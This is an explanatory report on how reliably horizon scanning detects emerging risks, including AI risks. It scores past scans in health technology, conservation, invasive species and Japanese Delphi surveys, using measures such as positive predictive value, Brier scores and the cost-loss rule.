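# Can horizon scanning reliably detect emerging AI risks before they arrive?

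## What horizon scanning is and how its reliability can be measured

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that few people notice now but that may matter later. Governments, health agencies, companies and conservation scientists all do it, usually by asking a group of people to read widely, submit whatever looks new and agree on a short list. *Models of Horizon Scanning* (Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, 2015), a study with recommendations for the European Commission, defines it as the "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". The British government still uses a definition from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, which describes it as a systematic examination of information to identify threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight*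 (Government Office for Science, 2025) repeats that definition. Neither definition requires that the developments a scan identifies actually happen, which makes it hard to tell whether the scan was any good.

### The vocabulary

Horizon scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs that something may be changing. The idea comes from business strategy. Igor Ansoff wrote about it in 1975, after an oil embargo had surprised even experts who expected oil prices to rise, and researchers have disagreed about its meaning ever since. In *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, van Veen and Ortt (2021) collected 68 definitions and broke them down into 30 keywords, 23 of which appeared in a tenth of the definitions or fewer. Under their merged definition, a signal is weak when it lies far from what the observer already knows and believes. For example,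 Steve Ballmer of Microsoft saw the 2007 iPhone launch, which anyone could watch on video, but dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient because he did not know of the subscription model that would make it affordable. If van Veen and Ortt are right, two panels reading the same news will produce different lists, and a scan's reliability depends on who sits on the panel as well as on the method.

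Horizon scanning is normally the first part of foresight, the wider practice of exploring possible futures to inform decisions. A scan may feed into scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures, usually without probabilities. Governments that publish scenarios tend to add that they are not predictions. Another common tool is the Delphi study, which surveys experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science, recommends a version in which 12 to 16 experts each name about ten issues. The organisers merge the answers, each expert picks the ten most important, and the panel then ranks the most popular 40% or so. The ranking measures how important the panel considers each issue, not how likely it is.

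In structured forecasting, by contrast, forecasters give numerical probabilities for precisely worded questions, and somebody later scores the answers against what happened. An invented example is "Will a court or election authority in an EU member state annul a national election before 1 January 2029, citing AI-generated media in its published decision?" Such a question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Here they would cover which bodies count, what "citing" means, and which document settles a dispute. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a probability.

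### How a scan proceeds

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2025) is the seventeenth in an annual series and describes its procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues that might affect biodiversity in the next five to ten years and that few conservationists knew about. They consulted an estimated 700 people to find these issues and gathered 96 in total.

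The organisers then set aside six issues about the current upheaval in funding as out of scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88. Each participant scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact, independently and in confidence. Because people tire when scoring a long list, the organisers sent it out in three different orders. They converted the scores to ranks and removed issues that more than 55% of the participants had already heard of. Participants could argue for keeping an issue, and one was kept this way. Thirty-five issues went forward to discussion.

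Before the workshop in September 2025, each participant looked into four or five issues that someone else had submitted. The group discussed the 35 issues one by one and scored each again after discussing it. The 15 with the highest median ranks became the published list, but nobody attached a probability to any of them. The list included the plastic fibre-optic cables that military drones leave behind in Ukraine, and the possible effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on how much land the world farms.

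Government scans tend to be looser. The Government Office for Science suggests starting with no more than ten scanners, each writing a one-page note a week. After six weeks, workshop participants place the signals on a grid of high or low likelihood and high or low impact, and pick perhaps four to eight drivers of change for the report. They do judge likelihood, but "high" could mean 30% or 90%, so nobody can check the judgement afterwards. UN Global Pulse's *Horizon Scan User Manual* (2023) describes much the same sequence of collecting, filtering, sense-making and reporting.

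Outsiders can later examine only what a scan's makers wrote down. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 scans from their own organisation, the UK's national scanning centre for health technology. Among the reports where each item was relevant, 46% explained how the team had chosen which signals to keep, and 9% listed the signals it had rejected. None included a registered protocol or an assessment of how certain the evidence was. The researchers reasonably point out that very early technologies often have no outcome data to assess, and that confidentiality agreements can rule out a public protocol. The missing lists of rejected signals are a more serious problem for measuring accuracy, because without them nobody can count the issues that a scan was right to leave out.

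### Three different jobs

People use a scan to notice an issue, judge how likely it is to matter, and prompt somebody to act. Success at one of these tasks is no evidence of success at another. The tasks correspond roughly to the stages of perception, interpretation and enactment that van Veen and Ortt found in the literature on weak signals. A signal can be lost at any stage. Ballmer, for example, noticed the iPhone but misjudged it. Many official scans stall later, when someone has to use them. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, observed that scanning often stops at providing information, without interpreting it or putting it to use. For this reason, Cuhls and colleagues had earlier urged the European Commission to organise a brokering function to get findings to officials who could respond to them.

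Many AI risks have already been identified. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with expert nominees from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "emerging risks" to mean those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and note that some already cause documented harm. Their list includes AI-assisted cyberattack, which a panel of AI specialists applying the conservationists' 55% rule would exclude as too familiar. For such a risk, a government still needs a judgement of how likely the harm is, how large and how soon, which a method designed to find novelty does not provide.

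Accuracy matters even when a scan is meant to improve preparedness, because preparing takes money and attention, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the flagged issues turn out to be real. Some defenders of scanning nonetheless consider accuracy the wrong test. The environmental news site Mongabay, in *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), wrote that the 2026 conservation scan aimed to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. This view has some merit, since it can be sensible for a ministry to prepare for an event that never comes.

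### Why "watch this" has no score

Most scan items are in effect instructions to watch something. One of the 15 issues for 2026 is the use of bacteria to turn waste plastic into edible protein. Sutherland and colleagues explain how the process works and note that further advances could cut pollution and take pressure off natural land. They give no date beyond the general window of five to ten years, no probability, and no threshold for deciding whether it has happened. If a single start-up were selling the powder in 2033, it would be unclear whether the item had been right. However well informed the item is, it can't be scored unless it is rewritten as a forecast, such as "By the end of 2033, will a food regulator in the US, the EU or China approve for human consumption a protein made by bacteria from waste plastic? 6%."

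Vague items are also easy to score too generously. The conservation scan published in 2016 flagged artificial superintelligence, a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues reported that the issue had developed rapidly, citing the use of AI to identify species, process images and sound recordings, analyse data and draw maps. These uses have changed how conservationists work, but they fall short of superintelligence, so whether the item counts as a hit depends on how strict the judge is.

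### Measures for lists and measures for probabilities

A list of flags can still have a track record, provided that the judges agree on what counts as "mattering" and on which issues were candidates in the first place. The measures come from medical testing. The base rate is the share of all candidate issues that turn out to matter. Sensitivity is the share of developments that came to matter which the scan had flagged. Specificity is the share of developments that came to nothing which the scan had left unflagged. The figure that a reader of the list most wants is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged issues that came to matter, and it follows from the other three:

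PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the proportion of all candidates that are both real and flagged, and the denominator is the proportion that are flagged, whether or not they are real.

In a hypothetical scan of 1,000 candidate issues, 10 will matter. The scan has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
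|---|---|---|---|
| Came to matter | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Came to nothing | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The scan catches 8 of the 10 real issues and raises 99 false alarms, so about 7.5% of its flags are right (8 out of 107). With perfect sensitivity and the same specificity, it would flag all 10 and still be right only 9% of the time. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would lift the figure to about 45%, because even a small error rate among the 990 candidates that are not real issues produces many false alarms. A low proportion of correct flags is therefore to be expected in any search for rare things and does not show that the scanners are incompetent. A flagged issue in this example is still seven times as likely to matter as one picked at random.

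Two practical problems make these numbers hard to obtain. First, the conservation panel publishes 15 issues each year, regardless of how many real ones there are. If only 2 of its 88 candidates were going to matter and the panel caught both, 13 of the 15 published issues would still be false alarms. Second, the table leaves out developments that nobody submitted, so a sensitivity calculated from the submissions alone will be too high. An accurate figure requires starting from the harms that did occur and checking whether anyone had flagged them.

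A correct warning is also of little use if it leaves no time to respond. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the first documented harm. The warning has to be usable because a remark that AI might one day cause trouble would have a very long lead time but would help nobody. For example, if a warning in March 2027 names the system, the likely victims and how the harm would occur, and the first case is documented in September 2029, the lead time is 30 months.

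The standard measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always yields 0.25.

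When events are rare, a Brier score means little until it is compared with the score for simply quoting the base rate. Someone who gave a 1% probability to each of the 1,000 issues above, with no idea which were real, would score 0.0099, which looks excellent. If the scanners gave 7.5% to each flagged issue and 0.2% to each of the others, matching the actual rates in the two groups, they would score 0.0094. That is only slightly better, even though they flagged 8 of the 10 real issues. If they instead treated their flags as predictions, with every flagged issue certain and every other issue impossible, they would score 0.101, about ten times worse than the person who knew nothing.

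### When a poor hit rate is good enough

A scan that is wrong more than nine times out of ten can still be worth paying for if precautions cost much less than the losses they prevent. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss that a precaution would prevent and C the cost of the precaution. The expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C divided by L. Meteorologists have long used this rule to decide when a forecast of frost or flood justifies action.

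Suppose that each of the 10 real issues would cause $50 million of damage and that heading one off costs $1 million. Acting on an issue is then worthwhile if its chance of being real is above 1/50, or 2%. A flagged issue exceeds this threshold, with a 7.5% chance of being real, but an unsorted candidate has only a 1% chance. Acting on all 107 flags would cost $107 million and prevent $400 million of damage, while acting on all 1,000 candidates would cost $1 billion and prevent $500 million. The scan is useful here because it moves some issues above the threshold. If the precaution cost $5 million instead, the threshold would be 10%, and acting on the same list would lose money ($535 million spent to prevent $400 million of damage). A 7.5% chance of being real can therefore justify a cheap response, such as commissioning a study or monitoring a trend, but may not justify an expensive one,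 such as a ban.

The rule assumes that the precaution works and that the organisation can handle 107 alarms, which a team that reports four to eight drivers at a time cannot. It also requires a value for p. If a scan gives no probabilities, the natural substitute is the hit rate of earlier scans, which is the most practical reason to score them. The rule stops being informative when the stakes are extreme. If a $10 million precaution might prevent a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the threshold falls to 0.001%, and no track record could distinguish a risk slightly above that from one slightly below. The case for acting then depends on the size of the stakes and hardly at all on the scan's past accuracy.

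### Warnings that undo themselves

Preventing a harm makes it harder to tell whether the warning about it was accurate. The 2016 conservation scan flagged the danger of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the sea ice retreated. In 2021, an international agreement took effect that bans such fishing for at least 16 years. Someone who checked only fish catches would count the warning as a false alarm.

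The distortion can be large. If governments in the 1,000-issue example act on the scan and prevent 6 of the 8 real harms it flagged, 4 harms still occur, 2 of which the scan had flagged. Its measured sensitivity is then 50% and its PPV 1.9%, compared with 80% and 7.5% if everyone had ignored it.

The same argument can also excuse failed warnings, since anyone who issued one can claim that somebody acted on it. In the Arctic case there is an agreement, but nothing links it to the scan, and Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot determine whether flagging an issue changes what happens to it. A partial remedy is to write the warning as two conditional forecasts, one if governments act and one if they do not. Scorers can then set aside the forecast whose condition was not met, although they still cannot learn what would have happened if it had been.

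### Acting before the evidence is in

David Collingridge described another difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it easily because few firms, users and laws depend on it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The most valuable warnings therefore have the least evidence behind them, and a panel that waits for solid evidence will improve its hit rate but lose its lead time.

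Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for general-purpose AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried about technology becoming entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues add that bad rules can too. In the cost-loss rule, this makes C larger than the expense of the precaution itself. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentioned early warning systems as a possible way to ease the dilemma, including arrangements in which new evidence of a risk triggers a mitigation agreed in advance.

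Researchers disagree about how much evidence to require before acting on a risk. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They want regulators to start with rules that help uncover evidence. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind concede that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but they reject waiting for proof where the harm would be severe. They still put off work on some risks until more evidence is available, because they expect people to foresee those risks before they materialise. This approach depends on warnings arriving early enough to prepare. If a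 safeguard takes two years to build, a warning eighteen months before the harm is too late, even if it is accurate.

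## Horizon scans scored years later in medicine and conservation

Very few organisations later check what happened to the issues their horizon scans flagged. Most that do are in health care or conservation, where regulators and naturalists record whether a drug reached the market or a species arrived in the country. Their results are the closest thing horizon scanning has to a track record.

### One flag in seven

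The National Horizon Scanning Centre in Birmingham used to warn Britain's health service about new medical technologies before they came into use. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) was the first study to measure the accuracy of such a system. It tested the centre's predictions the way doctors test a diagnostic tool, comparing the technologies the centre had expected to have an impact with experts' opinions, three to five years later, of the impact each one had had.

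| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 92–99% |

The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged technologies that came to nothing.

These figures imply that only about 6% of the technologies mattered. At that base rate, the positive predictive value is (0.71 × 0.06) / (0.71 × 0.06 + 0.27 × 0.94), or 14%, so a flag raised the chance that a technology would matter from 6% to 14%. Someone who dismissed every technology without reading about it would have been right 94% of the time, so the 98% is an improvement of only about four percentage points.

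The interval around the sensitivity is wide because it depends only on the technologies that came to matter, and there were very few of them. A standard formula gives a range of 36% to 92% for 5 hits out of 7. Working backwards from the other percentages suggests a sample of roughly 118 technologies, with 5 hits, 2 misses, 30 false alarms and 81 that the centre rightly left alone. One more miss in place of a hit would have lowered the sensitivity to 57%, and one more hit in place of a miss would have raised it to 86%.

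On these numbers the centre flagged about 30% of everything it looked at, so flagging at random would have caught about 30% of the important technologies, which is just below the bottom of the interval. The centre probably did better than chance, but the study can't show by how much. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would take about 80 important technologies. At a base rate of 6%, finding that many would mean following more than 1,300 technologies for several years.

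Simpson and colleagues called this level of accuracy acceptable. It is acceptable when the response is cheap, since a 14% chance justifies any precaution that costs less than about a seventh of the loss it would prevent. They also cautioned that early warning systems exist partly to control how fast a technology spreads, so a good warning may reduce the impact it predicted, and that expert opinion is an imperfect standard of truth.

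Because so few technologies were important, small errors by the experts would greatly affect the measured sensitivity. If they wrongly described a random 5% of the unimportant technologies as important, five or six technologies, most of them not flagged by the centre, would be added to the seven real ones. The measured sensitivity would then fall from 71% to about 52%, even though the centre's predictions had not changed. Experts who knew those predictions and leaned towards agreeing with them would raise the measured sensitivity instead.

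### Checking one scanner against another

Later evaluations of health scans have mostly used measures that are easier to obtain. Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, looked at how well the same centre identified and filtered new drugs. They used databases of emerging technologies, kept by the centre's users and by partner agencies abroad, as proxies for the drugs likely to matter to patients or the health service. This design can reveal drugs that the centre never noticed, which a study of the centre's own predictions can't do. But a drug gets into a partner's database because another scanner thought it promising, and agencies that read the same journals and talk to the same companies can all make the same mistake.

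An evaluation from Singapore has a more serious version of this weakness. The country's health technology agency identified 1,703 medical technologies between 2020 and 2023 and completed in-depth assessments of 20. In *Scanning The Right Horizons*, Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) compared those 20 with a 2022 list of the top ten health technology trends from Canada's equivalent agency. Fourteen matched, including five uses of AI in diagnosis. Ng and colleagues took this, along with good feedback from clinicians and policymakers, as a sign that the scan was relevant. But categories such as "wearables" are so broad that a match is easy, and the Canadian list dates from the middle of the period it was supposed to check. The comparison shows that two agencies were interested in the same things at the same time, but not whether any of the technologies went on to change patient care.

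Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *RedETS Horizon Scanning*, checked which of 338 emerging non-drug technologies later received a full assessment report. RedETS, Spain's network of health technology assessment agencies, had identified the technologies between 2016 and 2023. The preliminary analysis covered those found through the main sources (the biomedical press, PubMed and industry), which supplied about two-thirds of the total. Of these, 31% had a full report, and the scanners had identified each of the technologies with a report three years before it was assessed.

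Three years is a useful lead time for a hospital system. The 31% is harder to interpret. If reports take about three years, technologies from the last few years of the period had little chance of getting one, so the figure may be too low. But the network carries out both the scans and the assessments, so a report may show only that it followed up its own suggestion. The researchers also did not count the technologies that received a full assessment without appearing in any scan, so the result does not give the scans' sensitivity.

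### The 2009 conservation list

The annual conservation scan began in 2009, and ten years later its makers reviewed the 15 issues on their first list. In *Ten Years On*, they judged from scientific papers and news coverage that five issues had become widely prominent and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensors for monitoring the environment. Another six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

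The hit rate is 33%, or 73% if moderate effects count. Both are much higher than the 14% in Birmingham, but the two studies used very different tests. The Birmingham experts judged whether a technology had made an impact on health care. The conservation reviewers looked for signs that an issue had grown, and papers and news stories measure attention at least as well as they measure consequences. Synthetic meat could do well on such a test long before it replaced any livestock. The sample is also small, and 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

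The reviewers also asked 12 conservation organisations about the issues and found that awareness and involvement had increased for most of them since 2009. That is encouraging if the purpose of the scan is to get people to act, but it complicates the scoring because a widely read list can itself prompt some of the papers and projects that later make an issue look important.

The review's biggest gap is that nobody followed the issues the 2009 panel considered and dropped, so there is no way to tell whether the 15 it listed turned out to matter more. Such a comparison would be fairly easy under the current procedure, since the panel for the 2026 scan discussed 35 issues at its workshop and published only 15. In 2035, someone could ask outsiders which of the 35 had mattered, without telling them which were published. If similar shares of both groups had mattered, the final vote would not have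 improved the selection.

### Species that arrived, and species nobody listed

Invasive species are easier to score than most things on a horizon scan because a species either turns up in the wild or does not. In 2013, experts reviewed 591 species not established in Great Britain and chose 92 that seemed likely to arrive within ten years, establish themselves and harm wildlife. Roy, Peyton and colleagues (2014) reported in *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* that the group agreed on the ranking more easily than they had expected, and settled on broad bands of risk rather than an exact order.

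*Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2026) checked the list against records up to the end of 2022 and found that 31 of the 92 species had arrived.

| Rank in 2013 | Species listed | Arrived by end of 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 24% |
| All | 92 | 31 | 34% |

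The experts were very good at picking the top ten. Below that, their ranking had only a weak relationship with what happened.

Arrival is a lenient test, however. The 31 include raccoons, a skunk, and a lionfish that was sighted but not caught. Only nine of the species have established populations, and the authorities eradicated three others. If a hit requires a species to have become established, even briefly, the hit rate falls to 12 out of 92, or 13%. Peyton and colleagues did not measure how much damage any of the species had done, although damage was the reason for making the list.

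Peyton and colleagues also counted the arrivals that the scan had not listed, which is rare. There were 112 such non-native species over the same period, so the list included 31 of 143 arrivals (22%). They point out, however, that the experts in 2013 were looking only for harmful species and would have left out most of the 112 on purpose. In a quick review, the team judged that 24 of the 112 might be harmful and were unsure about another 22. Counting only the 24 as misses gives a sensitivity of 56%, and counting all 46 gives 40%. These numbers are rough, but they are more informative than a higher figure from a study that ignored what the scanners missed, because they are based on a real list of arrivals.

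Many of the warnings came late. Seventeen of the 31 species had appeared by the end of 2015, ten of them in 2013 or 2014. Hulme (2024) notes in *Trouble on the horizon* that the quagga mussel, which the experts had ranked first, turned up five months after the scan was published. Hulme also describes a European scan that named the red imported fire ant as a high risk, but the ant was already established in Sicily by the time the results came out.

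The yellow-legged hornet is the best example of a warning that arrived in time. It was in the top ten in 2013, and the British authorities set up an alert system for the public to report sightings. The first hornet appeared in 2016. By the end of 2023 there had been 118 records, and teams had destroyed 109 nests. The species has still not established itself, according to the report on the latest British scan, *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Rorke and colleagues, 2025). A scorer who counted only established species would therefore call this warning a false alarm.

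### Predicting the invaders everyone knows

The British experts had earlier records to draw on. Of the 31 species that arrived, 19 had already appeared in Britain before 2013 without establishing themselves. In Peyton and colleagues' statistical model, a listed species with a previous British record had a 52% chance of arriving, compared with 23% for one without. Species already present in more of the neighbouring countries were also more likely to arrive. Someone without expertise could have applied both rules using a database, and nobody has tested how much the experts' judgement added to them.

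The 2025 scan works in much the same way. Experts score each species from 1 to 5 for its likelihood of arriving, its likelihood of establishing itself and its impact, then multiply the three scores, for a maximum of 125. The resulting list has 145 species. The scan considered only species with a documented history of causing trouble in places with a similar climate. This is a sensible way to find the most obvious threats, but it excludes any species that has not yet invaded anywhere.

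How much this matters depends on how many invaders are new. Hulme cites research suggesting that more than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of establishing themselves in another region. Peyton and colleagues put the share at 25% for invasive species. Even at the lower figure, scans would miss a large group of species, however careful the scoring. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that some species, such as the blood cockle, have reached Britain without appearing on any previous list, and want a critical review of why the experts left them out.

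Hulme goes further and argues that these exercises are environmental scans, not horizon scans, because they gather existing information about threats expected within about five years. He says a horizon scan should look for issues at the margins of current thinking, over ten to twenty years, without trying to name particular species. He applies the distinction to an earlier scan of 14 future challenges in the study of biological invasions. Its participants raised military conflict as an issue, but not in Europe, and did not anticipate a global pandemic or the rise of AI.

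Hulme's argument affects how much we can conclude from the British result, even though a list of species likely to arrive counts as a scan under the broad definition that governments use. In this case, the best-documented success in the field, the candidates were already named species with known habits, and most had already invaded somewhere nearby. People who scan for AI risks have comparable information about familiar harms such as fraud, but not about harms that no one has seen yet.

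### Judges, misses and missing comparisons

The evaluations differ in what they counted as a hit, who decided, and whether anyone looked for misses.

| Evaluation | What counted as a hit | Who decided | Misses and rejected issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Impact on health care after 3–5 years | Experts | Included technologies the centre had not flagged |
| Packer and colleagues | Presence in other databases | The centre's users and partner agencies | Could include drugs the centre had overlooked |
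| Ng and colleagues | Match with a list of trends | Another country's agency | Not counted |
| Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues | A later full assessment | The Spanish assessment system | Not counted |
| *Ten Years On* | Growth in papers, news and effects | The scan's own makers | Not counted |
| Peyton and colleagues | Arrival in the wild | Leaders of the original expert groups, where possible | 112 unlisted arrivals counted; the roughly 500 rejected species not followed |

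People who made a scan are poorly suited to grade it. Peyton and colleagues deliberately used the same group leaders for consistency, but the risk of bias was limited because sightings are recorded and other specialists reviewed the decisions. The risk is greater for the conservation review, where somebody had to decide whether an effect was "moderate". It would be easy to have outsiders do the grading without telling them which issues had been on the list.

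It would have been useful to track the roughly 500 species that the British experts rejected in 2013. Some of the 112 unlisted arrivals may have been among them, which would mean the experts considered those species and misjudged them. Others may never have come up. A better scoring method might fix the first problem, but the second needs a wider search. Tracking the rejected species would also let researchers calculate specificity, giving a full set of figures like those from Birmingham. There is even less evidence from elsewhere in Europe. Peyton and colleagues cite at least four arrivals from the Cyprus lists, two from Ireland's and two from Italy's as evidence that the approach works, but they don't say how many listed species did not arrive or how many unlisted ones did.

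*Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2026) criticises the whole method invasion scientists use to score their scans. People look for the species on a list, so a listed species is more likely to be recorded than an unlisted one that is just as common. Peyton and colleagues accept that uneven searching may have affected their results. Seven of the nine land invertebrates on the 2013 list arrived, compared with two of the 18 freshwater ones, and the difference may be partly because few people survey river beds.

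Haubrock and colleagues also complain that detecting a species has become a substitute for stopping it from spreading or doing damage. They want evaluators to compare outcomes with what would have happened without a scan, using measures such as response time and the number of invasions prevented. Otherwise, they warn, scanning may turn into a "performative administrative exercise". Their demand is fair but, as they admit, very hard to meet, because few places have monitored invasions for long enough. The hornet campaign is about as close as Britain has come to such a comparison, but nobody knows how quickly the authorities would have reacted if the species had not been on the list.

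Ten years may also be too short to judge a warning. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it there until 2022. Oxford ragwort escaped from the city's botanic garden in the 1700s but did not begin to spread widely until the middle of the twentieth century. Scorers who checked a warning about it after ten years would have counted the warning as a mistake. They can set a deadline in advance, as the British experts did with their ten-year limit, and accept that some warnings that come true later will count as failures.

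### Why drugs are easier to see coming

A new drug can be tracked for years before any patient can buy it, because the company has to test it in stages, say which disease it is for, and then apply to a regulator, which has a legal time limit for its review. England's scanning service uses this information. Until late 2021, it notified the body that assesses treatments for the health service of drugs it expected to gain approval or launch within the next few years (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023, *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*). It has since widened its search to trials in Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore and automated part of the work (Khan, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting To Change*).

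The trail shows which drugs are coming but is much less reliable about when. The Birmingham centre used to ask companies when they expected to apply for a European licence and when they expected to receive it. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared the answers with the real dates for 123 drugs authorised between 2009 and 2013, counting a prediction as accurate if it was within a month of the real date. By that standard, companies correctly predicted 44% of application dates and 24% of licensing dates. Of the 80 drugs with both predictions, only nine had two accurate ones. When companies were wrong, they usually predicted too early a date, in one case by more than six years.

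Predictions made closer to approval were only slightly more accurate. In their abstract, Doos and colleagues write that 65% of the licensing predictions made in the last two years before approval were accurate, but according to their results section, 65% of the accurate predictions were made in those two years. Of the 63 predictions from that period, 17 (27%) were accurate, compared with 9 of the 45 earlier ones (20%). The one-month margin is strict, since a hospital can cope with a drug that arrives three months late. But the sample includes only drugs that won approval, so it leaves out cases where a company predicted a licence for a drug that then failed its trials.

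The best-informed people available made these forecasts, about products they controlled, in a process with fixed steps. The Birmingham centre could track technologies through the same steps, at least for drugs, when it predicted which ones would matter, and about 86% of its positive predictions were wrong.

New uses of a general technology leave no comparable trail. The maker of a general-purpose AI model does not have to list its uses, and customers invent most of them without needing anyone's permission. Some medical AI does go through a regulator, as a device. A scanner can find it in the same way as a new implant, and digital products were already the largest group in the Singapore scan, at 31% of the technologies identified in 2023. But a patient who asks a general chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine is also using AI for a medical purpose, and that use had no trial or application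 that could have alerted a scanner. Scanners also have no equivalent of the list of 591 species to start from. The lead time can be extremely short, because someone may use a model meant for programmers to write fraudulent invoices on the day it is released.

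## The record of government foresight, including on AI

Governments also scan for technologies that, like general-purpose AI, cannot be tracked through licensing records. *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a 2026 working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on 129 technology-scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025. Their organisers range from units inside national governments to international initiatives, and some now use AI to analyse what they collect. The OECD noted that early signals are hard to interpret and that the field needs robust standards. For the same project, the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI gathered 64 recent, publicly available scans, which it describes in *Scan of scans*.

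The methods are becoming more elaborate. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* describes an approach in which officials first scan for risks with help from patent data, crowd forecasts and generative AI. They then trace each risk's knock-on effects, examine how developments might influence one another, and place the risks in several imagined "Risk-Worlds". AI is already common in foresight work. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports that 60% to 69% of the practitioners surveyed use it for tasks such as scanning and clustering signals.

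The 64 public scans would give researchers plenty to score in the 2030s. Japan is the best source of existing results, because it has surveyed experts about future technology since 1971 and has several times compared their predictions with what happened.

### Japan's 70%

About every five years, the Japanese government runs a two-round Delphi study, asking experts when particular advances will happen over the next 30 years and how important they are. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), by a researcher at the institute that runs the surveys, describes a check of the first five, which date from 1971 to 1992. Twelve expert panels sorted the advances into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". About 70% had been at least partially realized.

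The success rate depends heavily on what counts as "partially" realized. The panels used the term when only some parts of a topic had happened, and also when it had come true from some points of view but not others. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates the two kinds of success and assesses each survey about 20 years after it took place.

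| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighting each survey by its number of topics gives about 18% of topics fully realised and 53% partially realised. Three-quarters of the apparent success therefore comes from topics that were only partially realised.

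The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect changes in the topics rather than worse forecasting. Later surveys included more topics about how widely people would use a technology, which panels find hard to judge and often mark as partial. They also included fewer short-term forecasts, which are easier to get right. The institute classed 24% of topics as short-term in the first survey and under 2% in the fifth.

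The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covered 1,596 topics, most of them from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had come true at least partially. The procedure was more careful than before. Researchers first searched press releases and news reports for evidence, then sent the topics they could not settle to a network of experts. People with experience of earlier surveys made the final decisions. The sample was slightly harder than a fresh one because it included 147 topics from the fifth survey that an earlier panel had marked as unrealised.

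None of this shows whether the experts got the timing right. Each survey gives a predicted year for every topic, but the panels that checked the first five surveys did not compare predicted and actual years because they often could not determine when a topic had been realised. Individual cases suggest the errors could be large. In 1971, experts expected a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and in 1992 they expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. In survey after survey, experts have pushed back the predicted date for preventing cancer metastasis, and in the ninth, in 2010, they predicted that prevention would be in general clinical use in 2032.

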